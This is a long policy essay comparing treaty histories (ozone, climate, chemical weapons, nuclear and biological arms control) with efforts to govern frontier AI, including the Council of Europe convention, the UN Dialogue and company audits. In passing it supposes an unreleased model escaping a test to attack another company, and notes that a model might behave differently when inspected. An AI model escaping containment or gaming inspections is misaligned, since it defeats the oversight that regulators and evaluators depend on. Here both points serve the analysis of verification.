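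The climate convention opened for signature in June 1992. European governments wanted binding targets for carbon dioxide, but the United States refused, and the text contains only an aim for developed countries to return to their 1990 emissions by 2000. In 1995 the parties agreed in Berlin to negotiate targets by 1997. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 required developed countries to cut emissions by an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. China had no target, the United States never ratified the protocol, and it did not take effect until 2005.

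The Paris Agreement of December 2015 covers nearly every country but lets each choose its own target. Parties must submit targets and report on progress, but they are not legally required to meet the targets. Between 1992 and 2015, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half.

| Problem | Framework signed | First binding limits signed | Time between | Dated mandate or public pledge before the limits | Major absentees from the limits |
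|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | November 1979 | July 1985 (sulphur) | 5 years 8 months | Ottawa pledge, March 1984 | Britain, Poland, United States |
| Ozone | March 1985 | September 1987 | 2 years 6 months | Vienna resolution, March 1985 | China and India at first |
| Climate | June 1992 | December 1997 | 5 years 6 months | Berlin mandate, April 1995 | United States (never ratified), China (no target) |

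Air pollution and climate took almost the same time to reach a first protocol, but European emissions fell substantially after the sulphur protocol, while world emissions rose after Kyoto. The delay before the first protocol is therefore a poor guide to whether the limits will work. The events in the fifth column are more useful for forecasting, because in each case governments set themselves a number or a date between 16 and 32 months before they signed limits.

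These are all frameworks that led to limits, and some others have not. The 1994 convention on desertification, for example, still has no protocol.

### Bodansky, Barrett and the question of incentives

Daniel Bodansky, an international lawyer, made the case for framework conventions in a 1999 paper for the World Health Organization, which was preparing a treaty on tobacco. He argued that a framework lets governments start work before they agree on the facts or the remedy. Regular meetings and shared research can then narrow both disagreements. A reluctant government may join because joining requires little of it, then decide as the negotiation gains momentum that it would rather influence the rules than stay outside.

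Political attention also fades. The Independent Panel's *International Health Law in Perspective* (2021), a paper on pandemic preparedness, recommends a framework with protocols partly to make use of political will. The early history of nuclear weapons suggests why this might matter. In 1946 an American report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and reactors. According to a study excerpted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, support for such radical schemes can be wide but "tenuous and fleeting". A modest framework could at least have preserved some institutions after support faded.

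The economist Scott Barrett doubts that meetings are enough. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he argues that a treaty works only if it changes what governments gain by joining and complying, because there is no world government to force them to do either. On this view, if a framework leaves those incentives unchanged, governments can point to it as evidence that they are dealing with a problem while continuing to cause it.

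Suppose, using invented numbers, that cutting a pollutant costs each of ten countries 5, and that each country's cut brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten. If all cut, each gains 10 − 5 = 5. But a country that lets the other nine cut without doing so itself gains 9, so every country is tempted to stay out. A framework convention that requires only reports and meetings doesn't change these costs or benefits.

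Now suppose that members restrict trade with outsiders, and that an outsider loses 1 for each member. Where *k* other countries have joined, a country's choice is:

- Join: (*k* + 1) − 5 = *k* − 4
- Stay out: *k* − *k* = 0

A country benefits from joining once five others have joined, but not if fewer than four have, so the treaty needs a core group large enough to attract the rest. The example ignores what members lose by restricting trade. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked roughly this way, and that Kyoto had nothing comparable.

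Ozone was also an unusually favourable case. Barrett cites EPA estimates from the 1980s that cutting CFCs as the protocol required would bring the United States benefits of almost $1.4 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country took part. The estimated cost was $21 billion. The gain from acting alone has rarely been so clear for carbon dioxide.

Bodansky and Barrett differ mainly over how far a process can change what governments want. The monitoring network for air pollution is good evidence for Bodansky, since governments found it harder to deny responsibility for sulphur pollution in neighbouring countries once they shared the measurements. But West Germany changed sides because of damage to its own forests. The climate convention fits Barrett's argument better, since the United States refused targets in 1992 but could join a framework without giving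 up its objection.

Whether a framework delays action depends on what governments would otherwise have agreed. In March 1985 the two sides were deadlocked over CFCs, so the Vienna Convention probably did not replace a stronger agreement. A framework does more harm when governments could agree on a binding limit but settle for less, though outsiders will seldom know when this is happening.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

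AI already has a framework convention. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed that day.

The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) follows the usual pattern. Parties must ensure that activities involving AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must report within two years of joining and periodically after that. Their representatives will meet as a conference of the parties. The preamble recognises the convention's "framework character" and allows for further instruments on specific issues.

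The convention leaves out much of what would matter for limits on frontier AI:

- National defence is outside its scope.
- Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law.
- It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
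- Parties must address risks from private companies, but each may choose between applying the convention's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures".

The exemption for research would be especially problematic in a treaty on frontier models, because these models can be dangerous before release. If an unreleased model broke out of a test and attacked another company, governments would first have to decide whether the test could have interfered with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The parties already treat private companies differently. Norway and the EU have declared they will apply the convention's principles to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) praises the convention's flexible principles but expects the exemptions to limit its effect.

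The convention has not yet taken effect. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a government record, 20 states and the EU had signed by late October 2026, but only the EU had ratified. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification on 15 May. The convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, since the EU is not one. A waiting period of at least three months follows the fifth ratification, so even if four states ratified in December 2026, the convention could not enter into force before 1 April 2027.

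Vienna took three and a half years from signature to entry into force, so a slow start does not mean a treaty will fail. But Vienna needed 20 ratifications, four times as many as the AI convention. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, offers two explanations for the AI convention's delay. Signing a treaty is easier than taking it through ministries and parliaments, and governments may also be wary of the conference of the parties, which could monitor them and gradually develop common expectations. The article draws on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but for now mainly lets governments show that they support its values. This is close to Barrett's worry about frameworks.

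The convention has only a weak procedure for adding limits. Its conference may consider supplements and amendments, but no article sets out how to adopt a protocol or what majority would be needed. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers must approve any amendment, which then takes effect only after every party has accepted it. Any party could therefore block an amendment, whereas a large enough majority can tighten the cuts under the Montreal Protocol. Governments that wanted limits could negotiate a separate treaty among themselves, but the convention would then have contributed little more than a precedent.

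China has not signed the convention and currently cannot. Only the organisation's members, the EU and the outside states that helped draft the text may sign, and China did not help draft it. Once the convention is in force, the Committee of Ministers may invite other states to join, but only if every party agrees. If the United States had ratified by then, it could block China. The United States has only signed so far, so it has no duty to report or attend.

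*What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, argues that, given the treaty's exemptions, later United Nations efforts may not produce a binding treaty at all. That inference is reasonable for a treaty open to every country, since even a mostly European group with similar values needed large exceptions. It is weaker for a narrow agreement between the United States and China, which would not have to settle questions of democracy or human rights.

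### The UN Global Dialogue

The United Nations offers a forum that includes China. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, together with the scientific panel that informs it. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that every government has an equal seat and that organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In the submissions, governments ranked help with building their own AI skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

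At that session the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust", according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). But the Dialogue is a place for discussion and has no mandate to negotiate an agreement. Its second session is due in New York in May 2027.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the main proposal from Geneva as a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing efforts to govern AI without creating a world regulator. Smaller groups of countries could agree on, for example, how to label AI-generated images or test models. Costa Rica suggested that interested countries try to agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways to report incidents. A framework convention provides similar things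 in its first years. If governments adopted them, later negotiators would have less to argue about, much as common sulphur measurements helped in Europe. Chatham House says, however, that the approach cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China.

The United States and China have treated the Dialogue very differently. Only the United States pushed back when the UN launched it in 2025, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China strongly supported the Dialogue and sided with developing countries. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reported a similar contrast at the UN's AI meetings in Geneva the following July, where Trump administration officials were absent and China had sent a massive delegation.

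China's enthusiasm is weak evidence that it would accept limits, because a government can support a forum that gives it an audience and imposes no obligations. Capelouto describes Chinese officials and executives in Geneva promoting their country's free models to ministers from poorer countries. China has also formed its own World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, while the United States has gathered allies in a technology group called Pax Silica. Broad membership also makes agreement difficult. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes the General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, as saying that finding agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible".

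| Question | Ozone (Vienna and Montreal) | Council of Europe AI convention | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty and protocol | Treaty, not in force in late October 2026 | General Assembly resolution |
| Regular reports from governments | Yes | Yes, once in force | No |
| Procedure for adding limits | Protocols, amendments, and cuts that a majority can tighten | Amendments that every party must accept, and no set procedure for protocols | None |
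| United States | Party | Signed, not ratified | Opposed at the launch |
| China | Party since 1989 (Vienna) and 1991 (Montreal) | Not a signatory, and unable to join yet | Supporter |

Another ratification of the European convention or another session of the Dialogue would be weak evidence that governments will limit frontier AI. A closer parallel to the Vienna resolution would be a decision by a group of governments, including the United States and China, to negotiate a specific limit by a specific date. Several EU ministers' call in Brussels on 1 December 2026 falls well short of this. According to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, Hungary's technology minister wanted the EU to take a common position and initiate an international agreement on AI safety, but the report mentions no draft, forum or deadline.

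## Partial deals and trial inspections before the Chemical Weapons Convention

When governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, they promised to keep negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. Unlike the ozone negotiators in Vienna, they set no target date, and the talks in Geneva lasted another twenty years. The main public dispute was over inspection. Satellite images cannot show whether a chemical plant is making pesticide or nerve gas, so someone has to go inside. In the last five years of the talks, the United States and the Soviet Union made several smaller deals with each other, and governments practised inspections at their own factories and military bases.

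### The deadlock and the 1984 draft

In 1972 the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a complete ban on chemical weapons without international inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments refused, though verification may not have been their only reason. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide prepared during the talks by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that armed forces still saw some value in chemical weapons and were reluctant to give them up.

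Japan suggested in 1974 that governments start with the chemicals they could monitor and add others as monitoring methods improved. The superpowers instead agreed, in private talks between 1976 and 1980, that a ban should cover all chemical weapons. Those talks ended as relations between them worsened.

On 18 April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented an American draft in Geneva. It included what became known as challenge inspections, which one party requests because it suspects another of a violation. Inspectors could enter government facilities at 48 hours' notice, and the host could not refuse. Smithson writes in *Still Rudderless* that the proposal "truly shocked the international community" because no American-Soviet treaty had yet included even routine inspections.

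The draft was less sweeping than the slogan "anytime, anywhere" implied. A five-member panel, which included both superpowers, had to approve each request. States could refuse inspections of private facilities, because the US Constitution protects their owners from unreasonable searches. Soviet diplomats wanted inspections to cover every private plant as well. In July their chief negotiator said the draft had created "major and hopeless tangles", according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes*. An observer could reasonably have suspected that Washington was asking for inspections it expected Moscow to refuse.

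But the negotiators used the American draft as the basis for their "rolling text", a joint draft that they revised every year. They put disputed passages in brackets and recorded objections in footnotes. UNIDIR credits this method with helping to "lock in" what they had already agreed.

### Soviet acceptance and the deals that followed

On 6 August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Geneva conference that his country accepted challenge inspections without a right of refusal. In October Soviet officials showed foreign delegates chemical munitions at their Shikhany military site. Four years earlier the Soviet Union had declined an invitation to see an American chemical weapons destruction plant in Utah, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists.

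The American negotiator, Allen Holmes, was one of the best-informed people in the talks, but at first he did not believe the most important signal, a Soviet offer of surprise inspections at six hours' notice. He recalled his Soviet counterpart making the offer in an interview published by ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomacy. The secretary of state, George Shultz, asked Shevardnadze whether Americans could inspect a suspected laboratory inside the Kremlin, and Shevardnadze said yes. Holmes changed his mind only after reading a speech in which Shevardnadze attacked the "barbarism" of Soviet officials who still wanted chemical weapons.

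In March 1988 Iraqi forces used poison gas on the Kurdish town of Halabja. Iraq's attacks on Kurds that year killed more than 5,000 civilians, according to the Arms Control Association's *Three Decades of Chemical Weapons Elimination*. After photographs from Halabja and hearings in Congress drew more attention to chemical weapons, France invited about 150 countries to a conference in Paris in January 1989. Iraq had already been using gas against Iranian troops for several years, but those attacks had brought no comparable response.

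The Paris conference nearly failed because several Middle Eastern governments wanted Israel to renounce nuclear weapons before they would promise anything about chemical ones. Holmes and about twenty delegations argued until four in the morning before agreeing on a statement that condemned the use of chemical weapons and supported the Geneva talks. The statement did not settle any of the disputed inspection rules. That September, Australia brought governments and chemical companies together in Canberra, where industry associations confirmed their support for a treaty.

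The day after the Canberra conference ended, Shevardnadze and the US secretary of state, James Baker, signed a memorandum in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The two countries agreed to exchange data on their stockpiles and to visit each other's military and civilian sites. A second phase, with more detailed data and inspections to check it, did not start until after governments had signed the convention.

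On 1 June 1990 Bush, now president, and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks under mutual inspection. The planned cut was 80 percent, according to *Superpowers to destroy chemical weapons*, an article on History.com. The two governments did not settle the inspection procedures on time, and the agreement never took effect. It still helped the Geneva talks, because it showed smaller countries that the two largest owners of chemical weapons planned to give up most of them.

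Even so, the United States wanted to keep a small stockpile until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined the convention, and to keep the right to use it in retaliation for a chemical attack. Many governments saw this as a privilege for countries that already had the weapons. On 13 May 1991 Bush dropped both demands and promised to give up chemical weapons completely once the convention took effect. An American-led coalition had defeated Iraq ten weeks earlier without using chemical weapons, which made the promise easier to defend.

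### Trial inspections at chemical plants

By 1988 much of the remaining work on the convention concerned private industry. Inspectors at a weapons depot could watch soldiers destroy shells, but at a commercial plant they would have to confirm that a banned chemical was absent while the owner tried to keep processes secret from competitors. Nobody knew how long such an inspection would take or how much the inspectors would need to see.

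The negotiators therefore asked governments to hold trial inspections in their own countries. A working paper of September 1988 described how to run one. West Germany followed it on 9 February 1989 at a plant that made several products, including a chemical on the draft treaty's control lists, according to its report in the Conference on Disarmament papers (1989). Later that month, officials from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency spent three days at an Akzo chemical plant in West Virginia. *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (Lewis, 1989) reported in March that Sweden, Hungary, Italy, the Soviet Union and Brazil had also held mock inspections, and that governments would exchange their findings that spring.

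EER Systems, a contractor for the American agency, later analysed more than 40 trials at military and civilian sites. In a typical industrial trial, inspectors toured the plant, compared its records with the owner's declaration and took samples. East Germany tested a challenge inspection at a chemical plant in 1990, and Australia reported a new trial as late as February 1992.

*The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) draws on these reports to explain how inspectors could work without exposing secrets. One method was to write a separate agreement for each plant, specifying in advance what inspectors could see and how they should treat it. Companies liked this, but it was expensive, and Sweden proposed dropping it so that inspectors could visit more plants. Another method was to sort information by sensitivity. A draft scheme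 had four levels, from facts anyone could read to records that could never leave the plant.

The trials also showed that good relations between inspectors and plant staff mattered. Several reports found that confidentiality problems were easier to solve when the two sides cooperated. Greco therefore favoured a West German proposal to choose some plants at random, since a manager would have less reason to see a random visit as an accusation.

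These exercises were limited because most governments sent their own officials to their own sites, and a company worries less about showing a secret process to its own government than to a foreign one. The trials could test whether a procedure worked, but not whether a rival would accept or obey it. The visits that followed the Wyoming memorandum came closer to testing that.

### How the trials shaped managed access

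Military bases were harder to open to inspectors than factories were. Cooper (1990), a British technical adviser in Geneva, wrote in *Inspections on Request* that the negotiators had first thought of challenge inspections as dramatic measures of last resort. As they came to expect real inspections, they had to consider what an inspector might find on a base besides chemical weapons.

Britain ran four trials at military sites using a method called random selective access. The inspectors chose some of the buildings, and the host opened only those. Suppose, for example, that a base has 20 similar buildings and inspectors may enter any five. If four buildings contain banned weapons, the chance of finding at least one of them is:

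1 − (16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17 × 12/16) ≈ 72%

If the weapons are all in one building, the chance of finding them falls to 25 percent. The host keeps three-quarters of the buildings closed but cannot know which ones to empty. The British concluded that inspectors could visit even a nuclear weapons store without learning its secrets. East Germany suggested a different method, starting with the least intrusive checks and going further only if doubts remained. The United States tested this method in two of its trials.

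The final treaty combines several of these ideas under the name "managed access". During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and switch off computers. It may also ask inspectors to choose buildings at random, and limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way. A separate annex protects confidential information, following a French proposal of 1989. The annex is as binding as the treaty's articles, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*.

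These protections made inspections less intrusive than either superpower had once proposed. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, and can delay their entry to the site for up to 108 hours while the two sides discuss its boundaries and the terms of access. That makes five days in all, compared with 48 hours in the American draft and the six hours Holmes heard in Moscow. Inspectors can watch the exits during part of this time, which makes a large stockpile harder to remove but might not stop someone from carrying out a few documents.

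Trial inspections at home also did not guarantee that governments would use or cooperate with inspections later. Smithson noted that two years after the treaty took effect, no government had requested a challenge inspection. She also described a routine inspection in the United States, the country that had done most to promote intrusive verification. The inspectors had brought the wrong power adapter, and their American escorts refused to lend them one or let them buy one, because an adapter from a local shop was not approved equipment.

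### Why chemical companies supported the treaty

The main Western chemical industry associations supported the convention in principle and met the negotiators regularly in Geneva, even though chemical companies had good reasons to oppose it. The convention would bring foreign inspectors into their plants, and they earned almost nothing from the weapons it banned.

Part of the reason was reputation. Iraq had built its weapons with imported chemicals and equipment, and in January 1989 the public learned that a West German firm had helped Libya build a suspected poison gas plant. A treaty gave honest companies a way to show they were not involved. Companies were also used to government monitoring of health and environmental risks, and a trial inspection let them find out what chemical weapons inspections would cost.

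Companies could also influence the rules by taking part. The Soviet bloc had proposed banning commercial production of a whole family of phosphorus compounds because some were ingredients of nerve agents. Western governments rejected this, and negotiators developed a Swedish idea of sorting chemicals by risk, so that most commercial products would face light controls or none. In June 1991 the associations submitted joint proposals on how to inspect civilian plants. The final treaty also restricts trade in some listed chemicals with countries that stay outside it, much as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. This gave exporters a reason to want their own governments to join.

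Greco thought the industry's involvement could help governments win support for the treaty at home. The trials probably contributed to this. They would have been much less useful if companies had made large profits from chemical weapons, because the companies would then have objected to the ban itself.

### The last year of negotiation

Challenge inspections remained in dispute after Bush's concession of May 1991. In July the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed that the host country should have to approve the boundaries of the site to be inspected. The United States had demanded inspections without a right of refusal seven years earlier, but it had come to worry about what foreigners might learn at its own military facilities. Some developing countries had similar fears. Greco called the boundary proposal the most criticised part of the four countries' plan.

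In March 1992 the Australian foreign minister, Gareth Evans, presented a complete draft with compromises on the outstanding issues. The chairman of the talks, Adolf von Wagner of Germany, followed with his own full text in June. Having a complete text helped because the conference decided by consensus, and any of its roughly 40 members could hold up a disputed passage indefinitely. Governments now had to decide whether to reject the whole treaty over one objection. The United States accepted von Wagner's draft on 23 July, and on 7 August von Wagner offered changes to satisfy other members. That day the conference agreed on a treaty of almost 200 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Decades, Accord Reached on Chemical Arms Draft Treaty* (1992).

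The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a critical American commentary, argues that Bush hurried the talks by giving up retaliation and strict inspections. This is partly compatible with the case for the trial inspections, because governments agreed once managed access had made inspections less threatening. Critics could fairly reply that a cheating state can use the same protections.

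### Which signals deserved trust

The table shows how long before signature each signal appeared, and what it could have told an observer at the time.

| Signal | Time before signature | What it changed | Value as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| American draft, April 1984 | 8 years 9 months | Gave the talks a common text | Low, because Moscow rejected its main demand |
| Soviet acceptance of inspections, August 1987 | 5 years 5 months | Removed the main public objection | High, especially after the Shikhany visit |
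| Attack on Halabja, March 1988 | 4 years 10 months | Raised public and political pressure | Low alone, since earlier attacks had little effect |
| Paris conference, January 1989 | 4 years | Renewed broad support for a ban | Low to moderate |
| First trial inspections, early 1989 | About 4 years | Tested procedures and protected secrets | Moderate, because a joint draft already existed |
| Wyoming memorandum, September 1989 | 3 years 4 months | Opened the superpowers' sites and data to each other | Moderate to high |
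| Destruction agreement, June 1990 | 2 years 7 months | Committed the largest owners to deep cuts | High, though it never took effect |
| Bush's concession, May 1991 | 1 year 8 months | Removed the American exceptions | High |

The most reliable sign that a treaty was coming was when a government that had blocked agreement reversed its position on a disputed point, as the Soviet Union did in 1987 and the United States did in 1991. The first reversal was a good reason to expect a treaty eventually, although nobody could have predicted its date from that alone. A conference statement was easier to sign and less informative than a reversal.

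The end of the Cold War may explain most of the entries in the table. Gorbachev wanted better relations and less military secrecy, so he accepted inspections for missiles as well as chemical weapons. The Wyoming memorandum and the 1990 agreement followed from the same change. Chemical weapons were also losing their value. The Arms Control Association describes ageing stockpiles that were corroding and leaking, and that could no longer be used with most of their launch systems because those were unavailable. If this explanation is right, the superpowers would have agreed to destroy their chemical weapons even without Halabja or the trial inspections.

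This explains the superpowers' willingness better than it explains the treaty's details or its wide membership. The United States became more nervous about inspections in 1991, when the Soviet threat was disappearing, so better relations did not remove the need to protect secrets. Better relations also did not lead to a later verification protocol for biological weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the United States rejected a verification proposal for those weapons because of concern about proprietary information. The end of the Cold War probably determined when a chemical weapons treaty became possible, and the trials and the work with industry probably helped governments finish one with inspections they could accept.

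### Evaluators and auditors for AI

Outside evaluators already test some frontier AI models, and two recent promises would expand their role. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give the evaluators access similar to what employees have. Then, on 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight in the accord. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord names no common auditor and no testing method. Crowell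 & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the text is a single page and that Trump called the approach "self-policing".

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment or what independence requires. Without these definitions, the audits could be hard to compare. A company could hire a firm that had helped design its safeguards, or limit the assessment to a few risks and leave out the most serious. Desai's company sells AI assurance, so she would benefit from stricter professional standards, but she is right that the definitions are missing. The chemical weapons trials at least followed a working paper and tested procedures from a draft treaty.

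| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Common rule to test | Rival government's role | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National trial inspections, 1989–1992 | Mostly each government's own officials | Yes, the draft convention | Received the findings | Completed |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent organisations inside AI firms | None announced | None | Promised, with access incomplete according to a critic |
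| White House accord auditors | Auditors or evaluators working with each company | None yet | None | Promised |
| US–China exchange on testing | Government officials | None announced | Direct participant | Expected in November, not confirmed |
| Joint test by American and Chinese institutes | Experts from both countries | Would need one | Direct participant | None reported |

Embedded evaluators come closest to trial inspectors in what they can see. They could find out which records reveal a violation, how long a proper check takes and which secrets it exposes. But their work does not test a rule that China might also accept, and China has no right to their findings. An accord auditor resembles a trial inspector even less, because the audit checks whether a company's own controls work. If the six companies wrote a shared standard, governments could later use parts of it in a law or treaty.

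The exchange of testing practice that Bessent described would include China, the missing rival. In 1989, governments also exchanged what they had learned from inspections, but by then they were all testing versions of the same draft treaty. American and Chinese officials could describe their methods to each other for years without choosing a limit for those methods to enforce.

A joint test by American and Chinese institutes would most closely resemble a trial inspection, but the two governments could start by copying the chemical weapons trials, each running trials at home without letting the other's experts into its laboratories. They would agree on a written procedure for checking, say, whether a company had declared all its large training runs. American officials would try it at an American company and Chinese officials at a Chinese one, and the two sides would exchange reports on what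 their officials had missed and which secrets they had seen. Neutral experts could observe if both sides agreed.

Some forms of managed access would suit AI. Inspectors could question a model without copying it, or check a random sample of training records. It would be harder to find an equivalent of the chemical test that shows only whether a banned substance is present, because a model, unlike a chemical sample, might behave differently when inspected.

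AI companies also have more to lose than chemical companies did. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricted a product that few legitimate firms sold, while a limit on frontier AI could restrict the most valuable product of the companies under inspection. AI companies' support for outside evaluation therefore does not show that they would support a limit, although some do want a binding law.

A successful trial would be weak evidence that a treaty was coming if governments had no draft to test. For example, no treaty requiring warhead inspections followed the American trial of 1967. The chemical trials, by contrast, began four years after negotiators had a joint text and more than a year after the Soviet Union had accepted inspections. The United States and China have no joint text on AI limits and have not agreed, even in principle, to inspect each other's companies.

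## Precursors that no treaty followed, and how much each signal tells

The chemical weapons negotiators had a joint draft, trial inspections and a permanent conference in Geneva before they finished their treaty. Negotiators on other subjects have had similar precursors without reaching an agreement. A precursor that leads to no agreement is a false positive, and precursors deserve little weight if false positives are common. Five failed attempts, from atomic energy in 1946 to autonomous weapons in 2026, give some idea of how common they are.

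### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 gave governments a stronger reason to control a technology than almost any event before or since. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created an Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the commission an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic energy activities. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

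Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban on the bomb first and controls afterwards. Only the United States had bombs at the time. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the American weapons remained, whereas the United States would have had to disarm under Gromyko's plan before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. In July, while the commission was meeting, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

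That autumn a committee of scientists from the commission's member countries, including the Soviet Union, reported unanimously that it had found no reason to think control technically impossible. The governments were still divided over who should give up what first, which the scientists could not settle, so the report was less of a breakthrough than it might have seemed. On 30 December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949.

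### The fissile material cut-off, 1993 onwards

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so a ban on producing them for weapons would limit how far any arsenal could grow. President Bill Clinton proposed such a ban in September 1993, and the General Assembly endorsed the idea by consensus that December. In March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, the successor to the Eighteen Nation Committee, agreed on a mandate to negotiate the treaty but left open whether it would cover material that states had already produced.

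Few negotiations have had more promising precursors. By 1996 the United States, Russia, Britain and France had said that they no longer produced fissile material for weapons. International inspectors already checked civilian enrichment plants, with methods that a treaty could use. American and Russian weapons laboratories were working together to protect nuclear materials, and in 1997 the two governments agreed to keep newly produced plutonium out of weapons. Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests in May 1998 made the danger more obvious, and in August the Conference on Disarmament finally set up a negotiating committee.

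The committee met for a few weeks. In 1999 the conference could not agree to revive it, because some members tied the cut-off to talks on nuclear disarmament or on weapons in space. In 2009 the members again agreed to start negotiating, but Pakistan blocked the talks from starting. It feared that a halt to production would leave it permanently behind India, much as the missile freeze of 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind. The restraint of the older nuclear powers did little to reassure Pakistan, because they had stopped only after producing more than they needed.

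### The forest convention sought for Rio

In July 1990 the leaders of seven large industrial democracies, meeting in Houston, called for a global convention on forests to be ready for the UN's environmental conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Fires in the Amazon in 1987 and 1988 had alarmed the public in many countries, and Brazil's space agency was using satellite images to measure the country's yearly forest loss. Thailand had banned commercial logging in its natural forests in 1989, after deadly floods that many Thais blamed on deforestation.

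Malaysia and India led the opposition. They argued that forests were national resources, and that rich countries had cleared much of their own land and now wanted poorer countries to preserve trees to absorb rich countries' emissions. Many developing countries also wanted more money than the industrial countries were offering. The governments at Rio settled for a statement of principles that was not legally binding.

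The same conference opened conventions on climate and biological diversity for signature. All three subjects had public attention, scientific support and the same deadline, so these precursors cannot explain why only forests went without a convention. The climate convention let each government join without changing much at home. A forest convention could have restricted how particular countries used their own land, largely for the benefit of others. This fits Barrett's argument that a treaty has to change what governments gain by joining.

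### The inspection protocol for biological weapons

The talks on biological weapons came closest to producing a finished text. In 1991 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention asked government experts to study whether anyone could verify compliance. The experts examined 21 possible measures and reported in 1993 that combining some of them could strengthen confidence in the treaty. Formal talks began in 1995, and several governments held trial visits to biological facilities. In March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a complete draft of about 200 pages.

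Von Wagner had finished the chemical weapons talks nine years earlier with a chairman's text of this kind. This time the United States rejected the draft. On 25 July 2001 its delegate said that the protocol would not help catch violators and would put national security and commercial secrets at risk. Similar equipment can produce vaccines, medicines and weapons, and even a small hidden quantity of a biological agent can be dangerous, so inspectors would have needed broad access to find such small quantities.

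The talks ended within weeks. That autumn someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The attacks did not change the American position, and in December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate.

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues compare this failure with the dispute over autonomous weapons and write that the same major powers blocked both. The comparison is useful but slightly oversimplified, because only the United States openly rejected the draft in 2001, while the firmest opposition in 2026 came from Russia.

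### Autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

Lethal autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without human control. Governments agreed in 2013 to discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework convention with separate protocols on weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In 2016 they set up a group of government experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

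From 2024 to 2026, the group spent 30 days in formal meetings on a rolling text. On 4 September 2026, it adopted by consensus a set of "elements" that describe the weapons, confirm that the laws of war apply to them, and call for human judgement and control over their use. The group's chairman, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, called this "a monumental result".

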